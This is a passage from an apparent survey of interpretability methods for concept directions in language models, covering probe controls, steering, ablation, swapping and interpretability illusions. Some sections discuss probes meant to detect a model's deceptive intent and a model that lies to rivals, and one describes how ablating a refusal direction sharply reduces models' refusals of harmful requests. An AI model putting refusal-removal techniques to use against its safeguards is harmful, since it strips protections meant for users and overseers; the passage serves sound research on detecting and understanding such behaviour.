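The result is a content-free direction, meaning one that no longer consistently contrasts evaluation with deployment. The prompts and the search over layers stay the same. Noël repeated this for four Qwen2.5 models, using two prompt formats because Manek's code contains both and doesn't record which one produced the published figures.

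Content-free directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. They exceeded the published scores in two of the eight cases, both with the 7B model, where the published score is 0.190 and content-free directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. The published score was two standard deviations above the content-free scores for one model in the first format and for two different models in the second.

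These scores are high partly because the measure takes the largest absolute value over many layers, so even noise scores above zero. The test prompts also differ in format, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993.

Nguyen and colleagues had used a control that was easier to beat, because the random directions didn't get their own search over layers. Their main probe had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. Even so, the probe's score would be 0.316 on Noël's scale, higher than any of the content-free averages. Noël didn't test their 70-billion-parameter model, so the result for small models may not apply to it.

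Reversing some of the differences would be a poor control for pairs as uniform as Noël's. If every difference is nearly the same vector, adding some and subtracting others usually leaves a shorter vector along the same line. The score ignores sign and length, so this "content-free" direction would score almost as well as the original.

The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported holds up better. Subtracting the score expected from the search over layers alone lowered the score's correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56, but Noël couldn't run the content-free test on those models. Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, is less certain. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically varied across about a quarter of the network.

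### The comparison words are part of the vector

A vector for a single word, like the one for oceans in the repeng example, also depends on the choice of comparison words, because it is the word's activation minus their average activation. Experiments on introspection add these vectors to a model's activations to test whether the model detects the concept.

In a simple model, each word's activation differs from the overall average by a vector of length 1, and these vectors are perpendicular. If two researchers use separate comparison sets of n words each, their ocean vectors have a cosine of n/(n + 1), which is 0.50 for one word, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100. Large, varied sets therefore give nearly the same direction if both researchers draw from the same kind of words.

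Suppose that one set contains only tools and the other only emotions, and that the words in each set share a component with squared length 0.5. As the sets grow, the cosine approaches 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If a model reports an ocean after one vector but not the other, the ocean component alone doesn't explain the report. Repeating the experiment with different kinds of comparison sets would test whether the report depends on the choice of set.

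### Deception and code correctness

Prompt wording also matters for deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

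The variance shares don't establish the paper's conclusion that probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A probe that responded to superficial features of the instructions would also depend heavily on them. The shares also don't measure the effect of wording alone, because some instructions target different kinds of deception, such as white lies and forgery. Changing the instruction can therefore also change the concept.

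Ribeiro and colleagues varied more of the procedure when extracting a direction for code correctness. They compared 576 configurations, covering the extractor, the prompt, the tokens, the training data, the model and the benchmark. The only consistently better choice was the difference of means, which beat PCA on both benchmarks. With a neutral prompt, the better choice of tokens depended on the benchmark. Averaging activations over the whole program gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75%, compared with 50% to 64% for the average.

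The training data explained 75% of the variance on BigCodeBench but 18% on HumanEval. Testing a direction on new examples of the same kind can be misleading. On BigCodeBench, the direction from the single-bug pairs described earlier was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs but only 19.6% accurate at choosing among the benchmark's four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised this to 32.9%, far below the 56.7% for directions trained on the benchmark's own programs.

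These experiments compare accuracies rather than cosines, so they don't show how far apart the directions are. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines between vectors extracted with four different cues. In Gemma-3 12B, three of them had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the fourth did not align with them. Sensitivity to the prompt therefore varies, and Noël's 0.37 doesn't hold in general.

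### Different directions can give similar results

Two directions with a low cosine can still produce similar scores. Take u = (0.5, 0.87, 0) and v = (0.5, 0, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.25. If the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the others, scores along u and v correlate at 0.97, because the first axis dominates both. This may be why some deception probes with differently worded instructions gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Two probes can therefore also agree because both respond to the same high-variance nuisance variable.

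Different directions can also have the same effect in steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that for small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the output by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the later layers respond. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. When v₀ is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is only 0.32.

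Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered two models with a difference of means and with a principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on traits such as sentiment differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Partly opposed vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions unless the parts that differ have no effect, so the classifiers may have detected little effect from either vector. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector also changed the next-token scores about as much as the original steering had, so it did affect the later layers' output. Other evidence does suggest that dissimilar vectors can perform alike. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07, yet they often worked well on the same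 datasets.

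## Intervention experiments: does the model use the direction?

Recorded activations can't show whether a model uses a direction. Suppose two models are identical up to layer 20 but have different weights after it. The later layers of the first model read truth from a direction v to choose an answer, while those of the second don't use v. Both models have the same activations at layer 20 for any text, so explained variance, AUROC, d-prime and split-half agreement at that layer are also the same. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change the activations while each model runs and observe the effect on the output.

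### Steering, ablation and swapping

Researchers mainly use three interventions. In the table, h is the activation, v is the direction and h′ is the activation from a second input.

| Intervention | New activation | Expected result if the model uses v |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | The output shifts towards the concept when α is positive and away from it when α is negative |
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | Behaviour that depends on the concept gets worse, while other behaviour changes little |
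| Swapping | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | The output becomes what the second input's value of the concept implies |

If a model correctly classifies "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true, steering it away from truth should make it answer "False", and so should swapping in the value along v from "The city of Tokyo is in Poland". Ablating v should leave the model unable to distinguish the two statements. A direction can pass one test and fail another. For example, if the model stores a second copy of the truth value along a different direction, ablating v may change nothing, although adding a large multiple of v could still change the answer.

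Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to work out which claims such experiments support. It has three levels, which they illustrate with refusal:

1. Association: activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses. It follows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.
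2. Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. It follows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
3. Counterfactual: for one particular prompt that the model answered harmfully, a certain change would have made it refuse. This says nothing about other prompts without further assumptions about how the model works.

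Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Every statistic discussed so far gives only first-level evidence, but the claim that a model uses a direction requires at least second-level evidence. Even with that evidence, the direction may be misnamed, as happened with Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text.

### Properties that a model encodes but doesn't need

Researchers had evidence of this gap before they studied chatbots. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on a network trained on this data still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary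 data.

Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network from random word vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Training on the task did not reward the networks for using tense or penalize them for retaining it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, which was about 94% accurate before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

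| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties in the study, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was only 0.085. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

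The phrase-boundary results are better evidence, with two qualifications. First, the table gives results for words that BERT could see. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the task it was trained on, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Second, Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the output, so BERT could have used it in an earlier layer.

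### Dividing a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these parts for the truth direction that Bürger and colleagues developed to work on negated statements. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements in this setting with an AUROC of 0.98.

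Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 in two ways:

probe alignment of feature i = |w · dᵢ|

model sensitivity to feature i = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = score("True") − score("False")

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the feature's direction and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance.

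Next, they removed sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But the probe's own score shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (by 0.24 of its value) than when they removed the shared ones (by 0.05). So most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones that determined the answer.

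The title suggests a broader conclusion than these results support, because the truth direction as a whole did affect the model. Removing it flipped 18.1% of the answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its angle to the probe:

| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
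|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the model. Ranking features by angle alone failed, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on held-out statements (12.2% against 8.5%), and the main experiment covers one model and one layer.

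In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", which they treat as further evidence that the shared features matter. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most flips were bound to go that way. Removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

### Directions that read well but don't steer

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a clearer case of a readable direction with no apparent effect. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risks after a paper loss than after one they have settled. They computed a difference-of-means direction between settled and open outcomes from 756 pairs of prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. This direction separated the two kinds of prompt in held-out data, including prompts written by a different language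 model.

They then added the direction while Gemma chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 11.8 francs at a strength of −50 and by 7.2 francs at +50, but a direction that controlled betting should have raised bets at one sign and lowered them at the other. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection barely predicted the difference in bets (r = 0.07).

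This is evidence that the direction doesn't control betting, but the model might use it for something else. When Gemma labeled each scenario as settled or open, steering raised the share of "settled" labels from 14.0% to 19.8% at +100 and lowered it to 12.0% at −100. This result is uncertain because the effect is small and some of the prompts accidentally repeated their instructions.

A steering experiment can also find no effect because of how it was designed. Jayabahu's mixed probe read the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding small amounts of its direction (up to 8.6% of the typical activation length) caused no consistent change in how often the model told rivals the truth. Jayabahu notes that the model already lied to rivals every time, so the experiment could detect only an increase in honesty.

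The best direction for reading out a concept can differ from the best one for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering with most domain-specific truth directions made truthful answers more likely, but steering with a direction that read out truth across domains made them less likely.

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which layer matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, trained a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. The probe could tell navigation problems from logic problems with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. They also removed the direction between the average text token and the average image token. Removing it at layer 5 lowered the model's accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on logic problems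 by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 20 did not lower navigation accuracy.

The probe was perfectly accurate because navigation problems contain words like "left" and logic problems contain words like "True". It was detecting the type of task, so its accuracy was not a good measure of spatial reasoning. A direction can also matter to the model even if it predicts a label poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text–image direction at layer 8 had a stronger selective effect than removing any of 100 random directions, yet this direction distinguished the two types of task with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

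### Why removing a classifier's direction can fail

Sometimes a direction fails an intervention test because of how the researcher extracted it. Take the two-dimensional example from the start, with truth along (1, 0), formality along (0.6, 0.8) and the widest-margin probe at (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out the probe leaves only the component along (0.6, 0.8), where the score is

±0.6 + formality

If formality is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a new classifier is still 80% accurate. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only formality, and a new classifier can do no better than chance.

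This holds in any number of dimensions. Projecting out the difference of means makes the two groups' average activations equal, so any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. Because the logistic loss is convex, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. So no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best classifier that gives every text the same score.

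*Null It Out* (2020) introduced the repeated removal procedure used in amnesic probing. The paper explains that one round is often not enough because several directions can partly predict the label. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference of means removed linear separability and disturbed the rest of the space less. The number of rounds a classifier needs is therefore a poor estimate of how many dimensions a concept occupies. In the example, truth occupies one dimension, but removing it with classifiers takes two rounds and also removes formality.

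An experiment on gender in GPT-2 had a similar result. Removing a classifier's direction lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and barely changed the model's text. The experimenter then trained a direction adversarially, so that classifiers would fail once it was removed. Removing this direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

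The direction along which the groups differed most had more influence on the model than the classifier's direction, which separated the groups sharply. Some of that influence may have been general damage, because the edited model also behaved strangely in a test about politics. The experimenter had first concluded that the classifier's direction mattered more, after mixing up two plots.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* compares methods for finding a concept direction on classification, steering and removal, using Llama-2-7b-chat and pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant event. Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%, compared with about 78% for the difference between "Love" and "Hate" and about 60% for random directions. But in later layers it steered the sentiment of the model's text much less well than the other methods did, and removing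 its direction had no visible effect on what a new classifier could learn. The difference of means and PCA on paired differences did best on the removal test.

The post attributes the poor steering to spurious correlations. These may contribute, but the probe in the example above tilts away from the truth direction to avoid the formality direction, even though the example has no spurious correlations. The removal test measures only what another classifier can recover, so it doesn't show whether the model used the information.

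Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions between these two extremes. With m as the difference of means and Σ as the covariance within the groups, they used

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions that vary a lot within the groups, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, w(λ) approaches the difference of means. The steering comparison used strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by equal amounts, so no direction could appear more effective simply because it disrupted the model more.

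For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

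The difference of means is a sensible default for steering and removal, but researchers still need to compare it with alternatives, because it sometimes does worse. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. The average of four logistic probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530 on the paper's measure of success, while the difference of means scored 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging the probes may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the difference of means changed the output significantly in fewer of the 48 combinations of model and dataset than any other probe did.

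### Concepts for which readout and intervention agree

Refusal is the best-known success. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes a difference-of-means direction for each of several chat models. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the models use the direction than a high AUROC would be.

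Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct but had similar effects when used for steering. After ablation, other components of refusal remained. An intervention can show that a direction affects refusal without showing that it is the whole mechanism, as Joshi and colleagues' second level implies.

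A direction found with PCA can also control the language of a model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran PCA on activations from English and Chinese sentences and used labels to choose the component that best separated the languages. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so the direction doesn't just control the writing system.

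Ablation was less consistent. Chinese prompts normally produced output with 89% Chinese characters. Removing the language component in early or middle layers did not change this percentage, even though steering towards English worked in middle layers. Removing it at the last layer lowered the percentage to 17.6%. Later layers can probably recover the language from other tokens or directions after an earlier removal, but no layers remain to do this after the last one.

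*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a smaller effect from steering along a direction extracted to distinguish a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering changed Qwen2-7B's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for random and perpendicular directions.

### When ablation and swapping disagree

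In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 53% of the time.

Ablating the answer direction at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect reversed. Ablating a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the activation along the answer direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. When Ding and Zhang copied the whole activation from a matching commonsense question, 57% of 42 wrong answers became correct.

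These results may not conflict, because the ablation used 30 pairs of questions that agree with common sense, while the other two tests used questions that contradict it. The model could use the direction for the first kind of question and something else for the second. Copying the whole activation is also weak evidence about any single direction. Layer 27 is so close to the output that the copy may only have replaced one answer with another.

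### Recognising a direction from the model's response

All these experiments measure a behaviour the researcher chose in advance. Another approach is to push activations along a direction and measure how strongly the later layers respond, which requires no labels or chosen behaviour. The idea is that models suppress small random disturbances, because features interfere with one another when there are more of them than dimensions. A push along a direction the model uses should overcome this suppression at a smaller size than a push along a random one.

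Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B tested whether models use concept directions. The researchers computed the differences in mean activation between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female prompts, with 30 prompts per group. They gradually rotated an early activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Rotating towards a difference of means caused a large response at much smaller angles than rotating towards a random direction. Most sparse autoencoder features behaved like random directions.

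The response also seems related to behaviour. Steering Qwen from English towards Mandarin worked best at a rotation of about 20 degrees, when about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The response peaked at roughly the same angle.

This makes the response a promising causal statistic, but it can't identify a concept. A direction that combines Mandarin with a change of topic could also produce an early response, and so could a massive activation that the model depends on. The three concepts are unusually prominent, so the test might miss a subtle one such as truth. A useful control would be the difference of means between two random groups of English prompts. If that also caused an early response, the test might be detecting something common to averaged activations rather than directions that represent concepts.

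## What intervention tests can get wrong

Intervening on a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. It can also have no effect on the output when the model does use it. Researchers need controls for both errors before they conclude whether the model uses the direction.

### Random directions change behaviour too

Adding any large enough vector disrupts a model, and even random vectors can weaken its safety behaviour. A concept direction should therefore have a larger effect than other directions that disrupt the model equally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *SteerCheck* for a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They computed the direction as a difference of means at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how much steering with it raised the model's score for the non-sycophantic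 answer relative to the sycophantic one on 128 questions.

Researchers often give the random vectors the same length as the concept vector. This doesn't equalise the disruption, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues instead matched the vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They adjusted each vector's multiplier c until the model's next-token predictions on that text had changed by about the same amount, measured by the KL divergence κ between the original and steered predictions. For small c,

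κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. Δs is the change in the behaviour score, and ∇s is the direction that raises this score fastest. With κ fixed, a vector scores well only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to the disruption it causes.

They drew 320 directions of each of three kinds. Isotropic directions are random, with no preferred orientation. PCA-subspace directions are random mixtures of the first eight principal components of the activations. Sign-randomized directions average the same paired differences as the concept direction, but the sign of each difference is chosen at random, as in Noël's content-free directions.

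The concept direction raised the score by 4.23. To pass, it had to beat each kind at a significance level of 0.01, after correction for three comparisons.

| Directions | 95th percentile of effect | At or above 4.23 | Corrected p | Result | Standard deviation of cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass | 0.014 |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass | 0.34 |
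| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail | 0.58 |

The direction failed narrowly and would have passed all three comparisons at the usual 0.05 level. But Luo and colleagues had set a stricter level in advance, so they still counted it as a failure.

Isotropic random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the concept direction's effect. Since v and −v are equally likely among them, any effect that reverses with the sign should average out. The 1.12 increase therefore suggests that disruption alone shifts this score. Disruption can't explain most of the concept direction's effect, because reversing that direction lowered the score by 3.90.

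However, the result doesn't single out one direction. Among the 960 comparison directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the target had 73% of its effect on average. Beating isotropic directions, whose cosines to the target are nearly zero, is therefore a weak test of whether a researcher has found the right direction.

### Why sign-randomized directions resemble the target

A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the target direction, even though randomly flipping the signs of the differences should remove whatever they share. The four directions that matched or exceeded the target's effect had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

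Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the concept direction. After random reversals, the component of the average along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the n pairs. The average's total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

In this experiment A is 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, A correlated at 0.98 with the simulated standard deviations, which were all at least 0.44. Using more pairs doesn't help. Reversal shortens the average, but matching the disruption scales it back up.

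A² is the share of the differences' average squared length that lies along u, or the explained variance in uncentred PCA. Cleaner pairs, such as Noël's nearly uniform ones, would therefore make this control harder to beat. If every difference lay entirely along u, about half of the sign-randomized directions would equal u, and the test would fail no matter how specific u was.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows less than it seems to, and recommend reporting A and the cosines alongside the p-value. They don't conclude that the test is invalid. Its p-value is correct if, without the concept, either text in a pair was equally likely to be the positive one.

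Their full test also required a good result on the questions that steering helped least. The direction failed this part against all three kinds because at least seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more. They don't know how often this part would detect a real effect, so they describe the failure as a lack of evidence for specificity.

A direction can pass the full test. In a later experiment with 512 test items, a direction for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. In all three cases, the direction no longer passed when the assumption about pairs was relaxed slightly. The detailed results on alignment also come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did that analysis after seeing the outcome.

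### A direction the model never uses

Swapping can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen using a small network, which I adapt here to the concept of truth.

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. The truth value reaches the output by another route, as a number s that is also +1 or −1. The model answers "True" when s + 2h₂ is positive and "False" when it is negative.

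The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two numbers. A false statement has the activation (−1, 0) and a true one has (1, 0). Replacing the false statement's value along v with the true statement's value adds (1, 1) to the false activation, which gives (0, 1). The output is then −1 + 2 = 1, so the model answers "True". The difference in h₁ between the two statements has activated h₂, which is normally dormant.

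The direction passes the other tests too. Its scores separate true from false statements perfectly. Steering along it changes h₂ and therefore the answer. Ablating it turns (1, 0) into (½, −½) and (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), so the output is 0 for both true and false statements. Yet the model never uses v. Replacing both numbers at once shows this, because the activation becomes (1, 0) and the answer stays "False".

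Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John are out shopping and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction so that swapping along it has the intended effect on the output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

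| What they swapped at layer 8 | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "can read" refers to three attention heads known to matter for this task. Removing the part of the MLP direction that has no influence on the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. An effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. The residual-stream direction worked in all three versions, so GPT-2 is much more likely to use it.

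Concept directions usually come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. A difference of means is also safer than a direction optimised for its effect. In the example above, the difference of means is (1, 0), and swapping along it has no effect, which is the correct result.

### The reply and later work

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a component along those directions.

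Their main example is the small network itself. In the original version, s is a third number in the same layer, and the direction along s is the faithful one. Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that can't affect the output and find that swapping along the rest has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the direction the model uses.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling the vector restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection. Rescaling also restores the illusory direction's full effect, so the test can't distinguish it from the faithful direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. Wu and colleagues' broader point therefore stands for this network. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss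 because swapping the whole MLP activation also failed.

They also point out that swapping along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components contribute to the answer, so a swap in one component that removes almost half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

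The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024). That version says that "naive" approaches can produce illusions and that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range, as with the activation (0, 1) above. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones. This is difficult partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a proposed test can't be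 checked against known answers.

### Flexible maps succeed on random networks

The hypothesis that a network stores a concept as a direction is a simple one. Some researchers test more complicated hypotheses using causal abstraction, which compares a network with an algorithm it might implement. They convert activations into the algorithm's variables with an invertible map, swap one variable between two inputs, and convert back. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

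Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs have different activations at every layer and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table, identifying both inputs from their activations and selecting an activation that produces the required output.

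The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but this wasn't necessary in the experiments, which used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same kind of sentence as the GPT-2 experiment. With a non-linear map, the test reached nearly perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, because the map had learned to do the task using the network.

Restricting the map to rotations and reflections, which are linear, restores much of the test's value. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but can't justify the restriction formally. If a model stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task,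 so they may have learned part of the task too.

New test data provides a separate safeguard. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, the non-linear map had low accuracy.

A difference of means is much more restricted than either kind of map, because nobody optimises it for its effect on the output. The theorem therefore does little to undermine it. But linearity alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the illusory direction v is also linear.

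### Real effects that a test misses

Suppose a layer stores two copies of the truth value, a and b, both +1 or both −1, and the model answers "True" when a + b is positive. Ablating a leaves b, so every answer stays the same. Swapping only a for its opposite value makes the sum zero, which is a tie. Ablating a does halve a + b, so a researcher who measured that sum instead of the final answer would see the effect.

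Ablating a direction that the network uses might not change the score, because later components can compensate for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions this "hydra effect". It also warns that when several pathways can each produce a behaviour, researchers can find incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

Testing one component at a time can also miss information that is divided among several. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in each attention head at layer 8 of GPT-2. Swapping along a direction in any single head never produced the intended answer, and using the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream after that layer succeeded about 69% of the time.

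The choice of layer matters just as much. In the residual stream just before layer 8, the success rate was only about 11%, because most of the information wasn't there yet. An intervention can also come too late, after other components have read the information.

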